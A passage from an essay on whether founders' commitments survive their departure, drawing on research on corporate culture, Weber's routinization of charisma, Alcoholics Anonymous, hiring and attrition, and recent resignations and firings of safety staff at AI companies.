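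Selection could also distort the results, since companies with weak or changing cultures might disappear from the sample. Li and colleagues checked companies outside the S&P 1500, private companies, and companies that had left the stock market for reasons other than a merger, and found that culture persisted in all three groups. But the share attributed to chief executives was 29% among companies that had left the market, more than twice the usual figure. Li and colleagues think this is because few of these companies had leaders who had also run another firm, which makes it harder to separate the leader's influence from the company's. It is also possible that leaders really do change culture more in failing companies.

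### Founders' blueprints in Silicon Valley

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which began in 1994, studied firms much earlier in their lives. The researchers chose technology companies in Silicon Valley with at least ten employees, most no more than ten years old. They asked a founder of each company whether he or she had had an organizational model or blueprint in mind at the start, and asked the current chief executive the same question about the present.

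The answers differed in what was supposed to keep employees at the company, how the company would choose them and how it would coordinate their work. There were 36 possible combinations, but Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, identified five main ones:

| Blueprint | What keeps employees | Basis for hiring | Means of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional standards |
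| Engineering | Challenging work | Skills for the task | Peers and culture |
| Commitment | Emotional ties to the company | Cultural fit | Peers and culture |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Skills for the task | Formal procedures |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills for the task | Direct supervision |

The "commitment" blueprint concerns employees' attachment to the company and has nothing to do with whether the company keeps its promises.

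Baron, Burton and Hannan (1996), in *The Road Taken*, found that a founder's blueprint influenced which personnel policies a company adopted and when, and how soon it appointed a full-time personnel manager.

Baron and colleagues point out that the founder's recollections predicted how many managers and administrators the company had at the time of the interviews, while the current chief executive's blueprint did not. This suggests that founders had not adjusted their memories to fit what the company later became. If they had, the chief executive's account of the present should have been the better predictor.

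Even so, about half of the companies had already departed from the founder's blueprint in at least one respect by the first interview, when the typical company was six years old. Among companies where a founder was still chief executive, 64.3% had kept the blueprint unchanged, compared with only 23.6% of those where the chief executive was not a founder.

This picture is much less reassuring than the one in *Set in Stone*. The interviews may explain part of the gap, because a founder who was still in charge could be describing both the past and the present, and people like to sound consistent. Companies that need to change may also be the ones that replace their founders. But the gap is large, and I don't expect these problems to account for all of it.

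The two projects also measured different things, at different stages of a company's life. Li and colleagues' earliest scores date from when a company listed on the stock market, and by then it may already have abandoned much of what its founder intended.

### What it costs to change the blueprint

Changing a blueprint drove employees away. In the 101 companies for which Baron and colleagues had staff turnover figures from 1991 to 1995, turnover was higher where the blueprint had changed, and the extra departures came mainly from the longest-serving employees. This turnover hurt the company's later performance. The evidence pointed to disenchantment among long-serving employees, rather than to recent recruits leaving because the reputation that had attracted them was outdated, which Baron and colleagues had also considered.

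*Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) then compared the effects of changing the blueprint and of hiring a chief executive from outside. The study followed 154 companies until June 2001, by which time 28 had failed. Changing the blueprint roughly tripled the failure rate. Hiring an outsider while keeping the blueprint had no appreciable effect.

Among the 42 companies that went public during the study, market value grew about 5% a month more slowly at those that had changed their blueprint under existing leadership. Over three years, that difference would leave a company that had kept its blueprint worth 5.8 times as much as an otherwise identical one that had changed it. Where the blueprint had changed and an outsider had taken over, growth was about 3% a month slower. Hannan and colleagues suggest that employees feel more betrayed when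 the leaders who made the original deal change it. Neither kind of change significantly affected a company's chances of going public.

These estimates rest on few companies. Only 18 had hired an outsider without changing the blueprint, too few to rule out a moderate effect. It is also hard to tell whether the change caused the failures. Rigoglioso (2007), in a summary for Stanford, quotes Hannan as saying that companies often change how they manage employees to cut costs, and reports that some did so under pressure from investors when money was short. Financial trouble could therefore have caused both the change and the failure. Hannan and colleagues reduced this risk by recording the blueprints before the failures happened and allowing for revenue, venture capital and market conditions, but acknowledge that they could not eliminate it.

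If the finding is right, a founder's practice is safer when employees regard it as part of the deal they accepted, as they may with Chick-fil-A's Sundays off. Even then, employees leaving in response hurts the company mainly the first time it drops such a practice, because once longtime employees have left, fewer people remain who would object to the next change.

### When a founder dies

Founders often leave because they have sold the company or because investors want a new direction, so it is hard to separate the effect of losing a founder from the effect of whatever prompted the departure. To avoid this problem, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change*, compared start-ups that had lost a founder to premature death with similar ones that had not. They found that the loss made a start-up less likely to change.

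The study covered 33,000 American start-ups between 1990 and 2015 and counted a move to a different industry or location as a change, according to Rice Business' *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded*. Rice Business reports that losing a founder made change about 24% less likely, while Knowledge at Wharton puts the drop at about 50%. Both say the effect was stronger in recessions. Kim and Kim attribute the effect to founders' unusual ability to bring together the people and money that a major change requires. They found no meaningful effect from losing non-founders.

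The effect was weaker when the founder had long experience in the industry, which suggests that these founders had themselves been resisting change. Tim Westergren, a co-founder of the music service Pandora, wanted listeners to discover lesser-known musicians through curated radio. He kept to that model for years while Spotify won customers by letting them choose their own songs. Pandora was sold in 2019.

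These results fit structural inertia better than loyalty to a founder's wishes. A start-up may go on as before because nobody who remains has the authority or knowledge to redirect it. That could preserve a founder's commitment by default, but only until someone with enough power wants to end it. A founder's death doesn't itself put a buyer or an impatient investor in charge, whereas WhatsApp's founders left a company that Facebook already owned.

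Dropping a promise is also not much like moving to a new industry. A company needs money, staff and planning to enter a new business, but it may be able to stop honoring an old rule just by deciding to. Kim and Kim's findings are therefore of little use in judging how easily successors can abandon restraint, except where doing so would require them to build something new.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, again used founders' premature deaths and found that employee turnover rose significantly after a founder's departure. The effect was larger in older and bigger start-ups, and among employees who had worked with the founder for longer. A company can therefore keep following its founder's decisions while losing the employees best able to explain the reasons for them.

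## How does a founder's personal authority become rules and offices?

While a founder is in charge, employees may keep a commitment just because the founder tells them to. The sociologist Max Weber asked what happens to that kind of obedience once the person who inspired it is gone. Most of his examples were prophets, kings and war heroes, but later researchers have applied his answer to businesses, self-help groups and magazines.

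Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, distinguished three reasons why people accept someone's right to give orders. Under legal authority, they obey rules, and obey officials only as far as the rules allow. Under traditional authority, they obey whoever holds a position that custom has made sacred. Under *charismatic authority*, they obey a particular person because they believe he or she has exceptional gifts. Weber's definition doesn't require the gifts to be real, and his examples include Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, who he allowed might have been a swindler.

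A purely charismatic leader has disciples instead of officials. The disciples have no salaries, careers or fixed responsibilities, and the leader can step in anywhere. The leader decides each case afresh instead of following general rules. In Weber's view every such leader takes the attitude "It is written …, but I say unto you …". A founder with this kind of authority can impose a costly rule without justifying it to anyone. The founder can also drop it the next day, because followers obey the person rather than the rule.

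### Why charisma does not last

Charismatic authority depends on success, because followers expect proof of the leader's gifts and stop believing if the leader fails for long. Weber's example is imperial China, where a drought or flood could be a sign that the emperor had lost heaven's favor, and he might have to do public penance or even abdicate.

Charismatic authority also depends on people who don't need a regular income. Weber called pure charisma an "anti-economic" force, since prophets and their disciples live on gifts and warriors on plunder. A few enthusiasts can live like this indefinitely, but most followers eventually want a family, a secure position and a steady living.

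Charismatic authority depends on the leader being there. Weber thought that charisma exists in its pure form only at the beginning of a movement, and then either disappears or turns into tradition, legal rules or a mixture of the two. He called this change *routinization*.

Weber thought the followers' own interests drove this change. They want their community to continue, and the leader's staff want to keep their positions in it. So the people who preserve a founder's mission are usually also protecting their own livelihoods, as the Zeiss employees were in 1947. This can make a commitment much more likely to last, but only while keeping it also protects their livelihoods.

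### Six ways to choose a successor

The change becomes urgent when the leader dies or leaves. Weber described six ways in which followers might settle the succession:

- They search for someone with particular signs, as Tibetan Buddhists do when they look for the child who will be the next Dalai Lama.
- They leave the choice to an oracle, a drawing of lots or some other form of divine judgment.
- The leader names a successor and the followers accept the choice.
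- The leader's staff name the successor and the wider community accepts the choice, as originally happened with bishops and popes.
- A member of the leader's family inherits the position.
- A ritual, such as anointing or the laying on of hands, passes the leader's authority to someone new.

Chick-fil-A is a hereditary case, because its leadership has passed from father to son twice. All six methods establish whom followers should obey, but none ensures that the new leader shares the old one's purpose. Weber pointed out that a hereditary ruler may have no charisma at all, because people now respect the ruler's right to the position rather than personal qualities.

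Ritual can attach authority to an office rather than to the person who holds it, which Weber called the *charisma of office*. A priest's authority, for example, comes from ordination and does not depend on whether he is a good man. Christian dissenters from the Donatists to the Puritans found this intolerable, but it allows an office to keep its authority through many ordinary holders. A modern, secular example is Naval Reactors, the US Navy's nuclear propulsion office, where the post of director kept its unusual powers after the founder, Admiral Hyman Rickover, left.

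Weber thought that turning disciples into a trained and paid staff was a larger problem than choosing a successor. The disciples may, for instance, set tests that newcomers have to pass. A charismatic leader can ignore such tests, but a successor chosen by the staff cannot. Routines may therefore bind later leaders more tightly than they bound the founder.

### What Alcoholics Anonymous did

Weber explained why routinization has to happen but said less about how an organization can do it well. In 1986 the organizational researchers Harrison Trice and Janice Beyer tried to fill this gap by comparing two American organizations that dealt with alcoholism and had charismatic founders. Bill Wilson co-founded Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) in 1935. In 1944 Marty Mann, an early AA member, founded what became the National Council on Alcoholism to change how the public saw alcoholism.

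Trice and Beyer drew five elements of charisma from Weber: a person with extraordinary gifts, a crisis, a radical idea for resolving it, followers who believe that the person has a link to some higher power, and repeated successes that confirm their belief. They also identified five elements of successful routinization:

- The organization develops an administration, separate from the leader, that puts the leader's program into practice.
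- Rites and ceremonies transfer some of the leader's charisma to other members.
- The leader's message becomes part of the organization's written and oral traditions.
- Members continue to identify with the original mission.
- The organization chooses a successor who resembles the leader and believes in the mission.

They concluded that AA had largely managed this, while the National Council had not.

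AA's history illustrates these elements. AA published its basic text in 1939 and later adopted Twelve Traditions to govern how its groups run themselves. Wilson handed over leadership to a conference of elected delegates in 1955, more than fifteen years before he died. Members also tell their own stories of drinking and recovery at meetings, so each of them repeats in a small way what Wilson did when he sought out another alcoholic to talk to. The National Council's work of educating the public and lobbying for better treatment probably offered no comparable ritual, so people could admire Mann's speeches without learning to do what she did.

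AA is an especially relevant example of restraint. Under its Traditions, groups should not accept outside contributions or lend the AA name to outside businesses, though both would be legal and could bring in a lot of money. AA kept these rules as it grew. By 2007 it had nearly 2 million members and more than 106,000 groups, according to *Twelve Defining Moments in AA History* (2008).

But AA may have been unusually easy to routinize, because Wilson's program taught members to rely on a higher power and on each other, and the Traditions put principles before personalities. For Haveman and Khaire (2004), in *Survival beyond succession?*, the main lesson of the comparison is that the two founders' different ideologies led to different routines and structures. If so, a founder whose message is "trust me" can't expect the same result from copying AA's procedures. Outside pressure may also have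 shaped AA's structure. Awbrey (2008), in *Becoming Bureaucratic*, compared AA with Narcotics Anonymous to study how surrounding organizations had pushed both toward more conventional structures.

### SEMATECH after Robert Noyce

Beyer later applied the theory to the American chip industry, where much more money was at stake. In the 1980s its companies were losing their market to Japanese rivals. *Transforming an industry in crisis* (Beyer and Browning, 1999) recounts how the industry's leaders came to present this as a fight for survival against an unprincipled adversary. Their radical idea was that fierce competitors should do research together. In 1987 they and the federal government set up a consortium, SEMATECH, in Austin, Texas. Its first chief executive was Robert Noyce, who had co-invented the integrated circuit and co-founded Intel, so his gifts were already proven. He died suddenly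 in June 1990, after less than two years in the job.

SEMATECH continued to operate, and Beyer and Browning treat it as a case in which an organization did routinize its leader's charisma. *Building Cooperation in a Competitive Industry* (Browning, Beyer and Shetler, 1995), an earlier study of the consortium based on observation, interviews and archives, helps explain how. At first, nobody was sure how rivals were supposed to work together. Then a "moral community" formed, in which people and companies contributed without expecting a specific return, and more formal structures grew out of their habits. Abbe's statutes at Zeiss also came after years of practice. In both cases, the people who had to follow the new rules were already used to behaving that way.

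SEMATECH is weaker evidence about costly commitments. Its member companies cooperated because they thought working together would help them survive, and they would have had reason to continue under almost any competent successor. Beyer was also applying a theory she had helped develop. Despite this work, the leadership scholars Jay Conger and Rabindra Kanungo wrote in 1998 that "we know almost nothing" about the routinization of charismatic leadership. The dissertation *How is charisma routinized?* quoted that line and tried to make progress by simulating Trice and Beyer's theory on a computer, with SEMATECH as its data.

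### How founders teach what matters to them

Administrations and ceremonies can pass on a founder's ideas only if people have understood them. The management scholar Edgar Schein watched a dozen or more entrepreneurs over several decades to see how they communicated their ideas. His paper *The Role of the Founder in the Creation of Organizational Culture* (1983) lists ten ways, from the most explicit to the least. The explicit ones include written creeds, the design of buildings, teaching, and deciding whom to reward and promote. The least explicit include how a founder designs the organization and the unspoken standards he or she uses to hire and fire.

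Schein thought three of the ten mattered most: the example leaders set, what they pay attention to and measure, and how they react in a crisis or when someone challenges them. A written statement of values is among the other seven. When the statement conflicts with the founder's conduct, employees learn from the conduct.

One founder Schein describes, whom he calls A, built a large chain of supermarkets and department stores. He visited the stores constantly to check small details, and even in semi-retirement he telephoned every day. Everyone could see that he cared about clean stores and satisfied customers. They could also see that he overlooked poor results from relatives but punished other managers for them. Some of his best managers left, and others became more loyal to one another than to the company.

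Founder C, who ran a manufacturing company, insisted that managers either honor what they had agreed to or say early that they could not and renegotiate. He scolded people in public for exceeding a budget without warning, whatever the reason. But he also taught them to do what they sincerely believed was right, and in practice this second rule took precedence. Employees learned that the company was less likely to punish them for disobeying than for doing something they knew to be stupid, and they complained that decisions did not "stick". C had taught both lessons successfully, and as a result people kept a commitment only until somebody had a better idea.

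A founder may also teach very little. Founder B, for example, set up financial companies, put trusted managers in charge and left them alone. The companies developed quite different cultures.

Schein argued that a group permanently adopts a founder's assumption only if it appears to work. Restraint is harder to establish this way, because a company that turns down a profitable sale sees the lost revenue at once but may never learn what harm it avoided. The founder's authority can make up for this for a time. Schein notes that owners can maintain practices that look inefficient, such as never laying anyone off, in a way that hired managers cannot. Hired managers have to justify their choices, and owners often bring them in to make the company more efficient. New managers are therefore most likely to question the practices that most need the founder's protection.

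A recent study of family businesses found a similar pattern. For *Institutional carriers of values*, Kupangwa, Venter and Farrington (2025) interviewed 17 people at seven Black-owned family businesses in South Africa, five of them already run by the founders' children. Founders and heirs used both explicit and implicit carriers to pass on values, and the heirs helped shape those values as well as preserve them. All seven families still owned their businesses outright, so the study can't show whether the same methods would have worked under a new owner.

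### When people value a method for itself

A practice with no visible benefit can still last if people come to value it for its own sake. The sociologist Philip Selznick used this idea to distinguish institutions from organizations. An organization, in his sense, is a tool for doing a job, and its managers will change any part of it if they find a better method. It becomes an institution when people care about its ways of doing things for more than their results. His 1957 book, as quoted in AcaWiki's *Leadership in administration*, defines "to institutionalize" as "to infuse with value beyond the technical requirements of the task at hand".

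This process, *institutionalization*, protects a commitment in a way that rules alone do not. Employees who regard a safety check as part of doing the job properly will object if a manager proposes to skip it, even if the manager can show that it rarely finds anything. If they see it only as a way to catch faults, they may well accept the manager's evidence and agree to skip it.

But members can also come to value the wrong thing. Selznick knew this from his study of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that Congress created in 1933 to develop a poor region of the American South. *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands* (Besharov and Khurana, 2012) explains that the TVA decided to run its farming program through local agencies. This looked like an administrative detail, and it won the TVA powerful local allies, who helped it survive long enough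 to build up its electricity business. But the allies represented relatively prosperous farmers, and the TVA ended up defending those farmers' interests and opposing conservation policies it was supposed to promote.

The TVA's leaders made reasonable compromises to help it survive, and survival gradually became the purpose without anyone having to renounce the founding ideals. Selznick concluded that leaders have to protect an organization's values deliberately, and can do so only through "mundane administrative arrangements" such as structures and procedures. A founder who cares about the mission but lets others choose partners or reporting lines may lose the mission through those choices.

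### When the founding editor leaves

If a founder's convictions hold an organization together, losing the founder should do the most damage where those convictions are strongest. Haveman and Khaire tested this on 2,593 American magazines founded between 1741 and 1860. The period suits the question because many editors campaigned for causes such as religious revival, the abolition of slavery or women's rights, while others just wanted to publish poetry or farming advice.

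To measure ideology, Haveman and Khaire counted words associated with zeal and strong belief in the prospectuses of 120 magazines, in which founders set out their aims. They used these counts to class religious and social-reform magazines as strongly ideological; political, women's and children's magazines as moderately ideological; and literary, general, farming, medical and scientific magazines as weakly ideological. They then followed every magazine year by year until it closed or the study ended, and recorded 2,040 closures.

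Magazines were more likely to close after a founding editor left, especially if they were more ideological. The departure of a founding publisher, who handled money and printing, had no clear effect. This fits the idea that magazines suffered from losing the founder's message, and not just from having to replace a manager. Ideological magazines were also at greater risk when one founder had been both editor and publisher, perhaps because such founders had less need to recruit colleagues who shared their beliefs. Ideological magazines generally lasted longer than others, but the advantage their ideology gave them seems to have depended heavily on one person.

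Haveman and Khaire also asked whether a tie to a church, college or learned society reduced the harm of losing a founder. They expected it to, because an affiliated organization can find a successor with the same beliefs. The tie appeared to help only strongly ideological magazines, and the evidence for this was borderline. A founder's commitment may then be safer when an outside body shares it and has a say in choosing the successor.

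The study has several limitations. Haveman and Khaire assigned ideology by type of magazine, so even a religious weekly with little zeal counts as zealous. They also counted every departure, regardless of cause, and some editors may have quit because they saw the magazine failing. Most importantly, they measured whether magazines survived, not whether they kept to their founders' principles. An abolitionist paper that stayed open after its editor left might have abandoned abolition to do so, which a paper that closed at that point had not done.

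### The founder's dilemma

A founder who wants a commitment to last has to transfer it to rules and offices, but its purpose may be lost in the process. An official can follow a rule exactly without knowing what it was for, and then has no good way to tell a harmless exception from a betrayal when circumstances change. A founder who keeps the commitment personal can explain what it means in each new case, but only until he or she dies, leaves or loses control. The founder may also change his or her mind, and employees who obey only the person have no grounds for objecting.

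Founders can reduce the problem by handing over early. Wilson gave up formal control of AA while he could still see how it ran without him, a chance Noyce did not have. But a founder who stays nearby can also keep others from learning to make decisions. As long as A kept telephoning from his retirement home, his managers could find out what he wanted and had less reason to work out what they would do without him.

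Schein instead favored promoting "hybrids", his term for insiders who share the founder's most important assumptions but have learned something the founder didn't know. Founder D, for example, believed in giving every unit of his company as much freedom as possible. As the company grew, this became expensive, and he began to promote managers from manufacturing, who also believed in individual freedom but had learned that some kinds of work need tight control. Longtime colleagues found them hard-nosed but were relieved that they were not outsiders. Schein thought this was probably the only way to change such a culture successfully, because an outsider is likely to give up in frustration or be rejected as too foreign.

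Even this requires someone to decide which of the founder's assumptions are essential. D could decide this himself because he was still in charge. After a founder dies, the successors decide, and they can use the founder's name to defend whichever assumptions they prefer to keep.

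## Do the people a company hires and keeps carry its commitments?

Schein's advice to promote insiders who share the founder's assumptions applies to a few senior jobs. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider extended a similar idea to the whole workforce. In his 1987 article "The People Make the Place", he argued that how an organization behaves depends mainly on the kinds of people in it. If so, a founder's commitment might last without many rules, because the company would keep hiring people who would have made the same commitment.

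### Attraction, selection and attrition

Schneider's theory starts with the founder's goals, which he took to express the founder's personality. According to Giberson's *Embedding Leader Traits*, these goals attract people who resemble the founder, the founder hires the applicants who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit eventually leave. The people who remain then attract and choose the next group, so Jackson and Chung's *The People Make the Place Complicated* describes the process as a cycle.

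Suppose an engineer starts a company because accidents worry her. Cautious engineers apply, she hires the most careful of them, and anyone who finds the constant safety checks tedious soon leaves. Thirty years later, nobody at the company has met her, but most of the staff would object if a manager proposed dropping the checks.

Schneider (2020) still held this view decades later, in *People Management in Work Organizations*, and blamed the failure of the Chrysler and Mercedes merger on the different kinds of people in the two companies, though the failure surely had other causes.

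In the theory, however, the cycle does not depend on the founder. If a successor sets different goals, those goals will attract different people, and the cycle will start to reinforce the successor's goals instead.

Schneider also warned that a company full of similar people may become ingrown and resist change, as Billsberry explains in *ASA Theory*. In *The Attraction-Selection-Attrition Model of Organizational Behavior and the Homogeneity of Managerial Personality*, Denton (1999) suggested that this might be one reason established retailers were losing online sales to start-ups. Resistance to change can also protect a founder's commitment, but only while the company stays in business.

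### Do companies become more uniform?

In *Personality and organizations*, Schneider, Smith and colleagues examined about 13,000 managers from 142 American organizations and found that managers' personalities differed between organizations. The study accounted for industry, so differences between industries alone don't explain the result. But it looked at managers at only one point in time, so it cannot show how the differences arose.

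To look for the leader's influence, Giberson recruited 32 organizations in the American Midwest, most of them small. In 18 of them, the leader was also the founder. The leaders and 467 employees they had helped to select filled in questionnaires on five personality traits and ten values. Giberson compared each leader's profile with the average profile of the employees. The correlation was positive in 29 of the 32 organizations and averaged 0.48, where 1 would mean that the two profiles rose and fell together perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated.

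That figure probably overstates the resemblance. Most people rate themselves as more kind than power-hungry, for instance, so even strangers' profiles will tend to match. Giberson also compared leaders and staff one trait at a time, which avoids this problem, and found weaker links. Of the five personality traits, only agreeableness had a significant correlation, at 0.34. Among the values, benevolence had the strongest correlation, at 0.43. The leaders also handed out the questionnaires themselves, so they may have favored employees they got along with.

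Giberson found little relation between leaders' traits and how their organizations worked. He tested 165 correlations between these traits and features such as teams, pay schemes and layers of management. Only nine were significant, about as many as would be expected by chance. Hiring people like the founder may therefore not be enough to reproduce the founder's rules.

In *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, In-Sue Oh and four colleagues followed employees over time to find out which stage of the cycle matters most. The employees worked at a manufacturer, a bank and a pharmaceutical company in South Korea, according to Fox School of Business' *Do Birds of a Feather Fly to Work Together?* Selection did the most to make employees within each company alike, while attraction did the most to make the companies differ from one another. The growing similarity within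 companies was clearest for extraversion.

The evidence that misfits leave is weaker. Bretz and Dreher (1990), in *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis*, reanalyzed the records of 529 people who joined a multinational oil company between 1964 and 1966 and took a company personality test within two years of arriving. Over fifteen years, 355 left, mostly by choice. The 174 who stayed had much the same average scores as those who left and were no more alike than the original group. The sample was large enough to detect an effect that explained just 1% of the variation.

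Denton's own study, of 87 bookstore managers, also gave mixed results. Longer-serving managers were not significantly more alike than newer ones. In districts where managers had served longer, they varied more in extraversion, the trait on which the Korean employees had converged, though he had only fifteen districts to compare.

Bretz and Dreher recommended that researchers study attitudes, interests and values instead of personality. Studying these would also be more useful for understanding commitments, since extraverts are no more likely than introverts to object when their company breaks a promise.

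### When employees and managers have different values

In *Value Dissonance at Work*, Delfino and Espinosa (2025) studied values at a bank with more than 200,000 employees. They gave staff and managers a list of eleven qualities, such as thrift, unselfishness and religious faith, and asked which five were most important to teach children. They then measured how far each employee's choices differed from their manager's.

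Delfino and Espinosa found that among more than 35,000 employees in over 50 countries, those whose values differed most from their manager's were about 6% less productive than those whose values differed least. They also followed British employees for three years. Among those who had disagreed strongly with their manager's values and then changed managers, employees whose new manager had closer values improved relative to those who were still badly matched.

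The mismatch with managers did not make people more likely to leave. In *Set in Stone*, by contrast, employees whose estimated values fitted the company were more likely to stay. One possible reason for the difference is that people often go into banking for the pay, and may put up with a manager whose values they don't share. Also, one study compared employees with their managers and the other compared them with the company, and a person can disagree with a manager but still like the company.

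Employees at the bank who were badly matched with their managers were less likely to discuss their progress, attend informal meetings or voice concerns. If the same happens elsewhere, a new manager who cares little for a founder's commitment may hear few objections, even if the employees who believe in it remain. Differences between teammates had no comparable effect on performance. A founder who wants staff to carry a commitment should therefore worry most about who becomes a manager.

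### How growth dilutes the founding staff

Selection takes time, which a fast-growing company may not have. Suppose all 200 people at a company's headquarters believe in a commitment when the company makes it. Each year 15% of the staff leave, and the company hires enough people to double its headcount.

| Years later | Headcount | Founding-era staff | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 100% |
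| 1 | 400 | 170 | 42.5% |
| 2 | 800 | 145 | 18% |
| 3 | 1,600 | 123 | 8% |

The original employees' share of the staff shrinks mainly because the company grows. Even if none of the original 200 had left, they would make up only 12.5% of the staff after three years. If the company had stayed at 200 people and replaced those who left, the original employees would still make up 61%.

Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of its safety reports for major product launches, resigned in the fall of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that after three and a half years at the company, which was then almost eleven years old, he considered himself "among the longest-tenured employees".

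Early employees can have more influence than their 8% share suggests, because they often hold senior jobs and decide whom to hire. But they can't do much of the work themselves. To grow this fast, the company in the example has to hire 1,610 people in three years, 920 of them in the third year.

Its commitment then depends almost entirely on the newcomers. If a share *h* of them support it, and supporters leave at the same rate as everyone else, supporters make up 0.077 + 0.923*h* of the staff after three years. For 80% of the staff to support the commitment, 78% of the people hired must support it. If the company hires without considering the commitment, from a population in which 30% support it, support falls to about 35%.

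*Socialization*, through which newcomers learn an organization's ways, can make up some of the difference. If training and example win over half of the newcomers who did not already agree, support after three years is about 68% instead of 35%. Harrison and Carroll build a fuller model of hiring, socialization and turnover in *Culture and Demography in Organizations* and explore it with computer simulations.

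The difficulty is finding enough teachers. In the third year, the 920 newcomers learn from 680 colleagues, of whom only 123 were there when the company made the commitment. Most newcomers therefore hear about it from someone who wasn't there. Abbe spent two hours a day for two years training one successor at Zeiss, and training like that is impossible with twelve later hires for each founding-era employee.

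Hiring for belief in a commitment is difficult too. Schneider cites research by Peter Cappelli of the Wharton School showing that companies make about 60% of their hires without formally testing even ability or job knowledge. Delfino and Espinosa warn that employees may misreport their values if companies use those values to assign teams, and job applicants have at least as much reason to misreport theirs.

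Success may also weaken attraction. A small company with an unusual mission and uncertain prospects will appeal mostly to people who care about the mission. Once it is rich and famous, many people will apply regardless of its commitments. Anthropic, for example, was preparing in September 2026 for a stock-market listing that could value it at nearly $2 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

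### When the believers leave

People who dislike a company's commitment have a reason to leave while the company keeps it, but once the company starts to drift, the people who care most about the commitment become the misfits. If they resign in protest, fewer people remain to object to the next step. In the example above, if founding-era staff left at 30% a year instead of 15%, only 69 of them would remain after three years, or about 4% of the staff. In the Stanford project, the employees who left when a company changed its blueprint were mainly the longest-serving ones.

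AI companies have lost many safety staff, starting with the group that left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI may have lost some of its most safety-minded people then, since Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety. But founding a company also brings money and control, so Anthropic's reputation does not show why each person left.

Some people who left OpenAI later gave explicit reasons. When Jan Leike, who co-led its team on controlling AI systems smarter than people, left in May 2024, he publicly said that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Miles Brundage, another long-serving safety researcher, left that October, as Meyer (2024) reports in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*. According to the newsletter Memorandum, he cited constraints on publishing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also left, told Fortune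 (2024) that he suspected other departing colleagues shared his view that OpenAI was not ready for the technology it was close to building. His statement is evidence of his own reasons but only a guess about theirs, since he could not speak for all of them.

Two researchers left AI companies within days of each other in February 2026. 10News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its advertising plans and warned that it risked repeating social media's mistake of optimizing for engagement. WhatsApp's founders had also objected to advertising. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, gave no specific reason for leaving. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as saying he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", which could be a complaint about Anthropic but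 could also describe almost any workplace.

The timing of a departure can also mislead about its cause. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was leaving in July 2026 as the company put its safety teams under a research executive. Heidecke may have left because he objected to the change, or the company may have reorganized partly because he was leaving.

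Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", but he also told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would lead it to do so later. He left after only four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares. Giving up the shares makes his sincerity easier to believe, but he had little time to see whether Anthropic was changing.

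Coxon's account also suggests a limit to selection. He said that Anthropic's staff understood the dangers well but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior people at AI companies are the most worried. A company can therefore hire people who share its founders' fears and still not get restraint from them, if they also accept the founders' reasons for going ahead. Schneider's warning about uniformity applies here, because a staff chosen for its faith in the company may be slow to question those reasons.

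Resignations alone can't show that the share of employees who believe in a company's commitments is shrinking. A growing company loses more people each year even if its departure rate stays the same, and reporters are more likely to cover an alarming resignation letter than a quiet move to another job. A better test would compare how often safety staff and other employees leave, and check whether their replacements hold similar views to theirs.

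People who leave a company can also help its commitments from outside. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, report a surge of public attention to AI risk in the following days, though calls by AI companies' chief executives for a slowdown added to it. People who leave may also take their views to a company that will act on them, as Anthropic's founders may have done. Neither speaking publicly nor moving to another company helps much with decisions that only insiders know about.

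Others have objected without leaving. Marks and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported some of Coxon's claims and kept their jobs. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Employees who stay can still see what the company is doing and argue about it, but the company can dismiss them.

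In October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three said they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged others from speaking openly. Employees who see a colleague fired after a dispute about safety may well become more cautious, whatever the real reason.

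Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI systems. If OpenAI still intends to keep those commitments, someone else will have to take over that work and learn what the company promised and why.

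## How do organizations remember or forget the reasons for a commitment?

Someone who takes over a commitment can usually find out what the company promised, because the rule is in a manual or colleagues already follow it. The reason for the promise is often harder to find. Organizational memory includes both the promise and the reason for it.

### Where organizations keep what they know

In *Organizational Memory*, the management scholars James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson (1991) set out an influential list of the places where an organization can keep what it knows. Suppose a worker at a chemical plant once trusted a valve that leaked, and the plant now forbids anyone to open a pipe without first sealing it off with a metal plate. On Walsh and Ungson's list, the plant could keep this knowledge in six places:

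- Individuals: people who were there remember the accident.
- Culture: workers tell newcomers the story and disapprove of anyone who skips the plate.
- Transformations, meaning the procedures that turn inputs into outputs: fitting the plate is a step in every repair.
- Structures: one supervisor's job includes checking the plate.
- Ecology, or the physical workplace: the plates hang beside the pipes.
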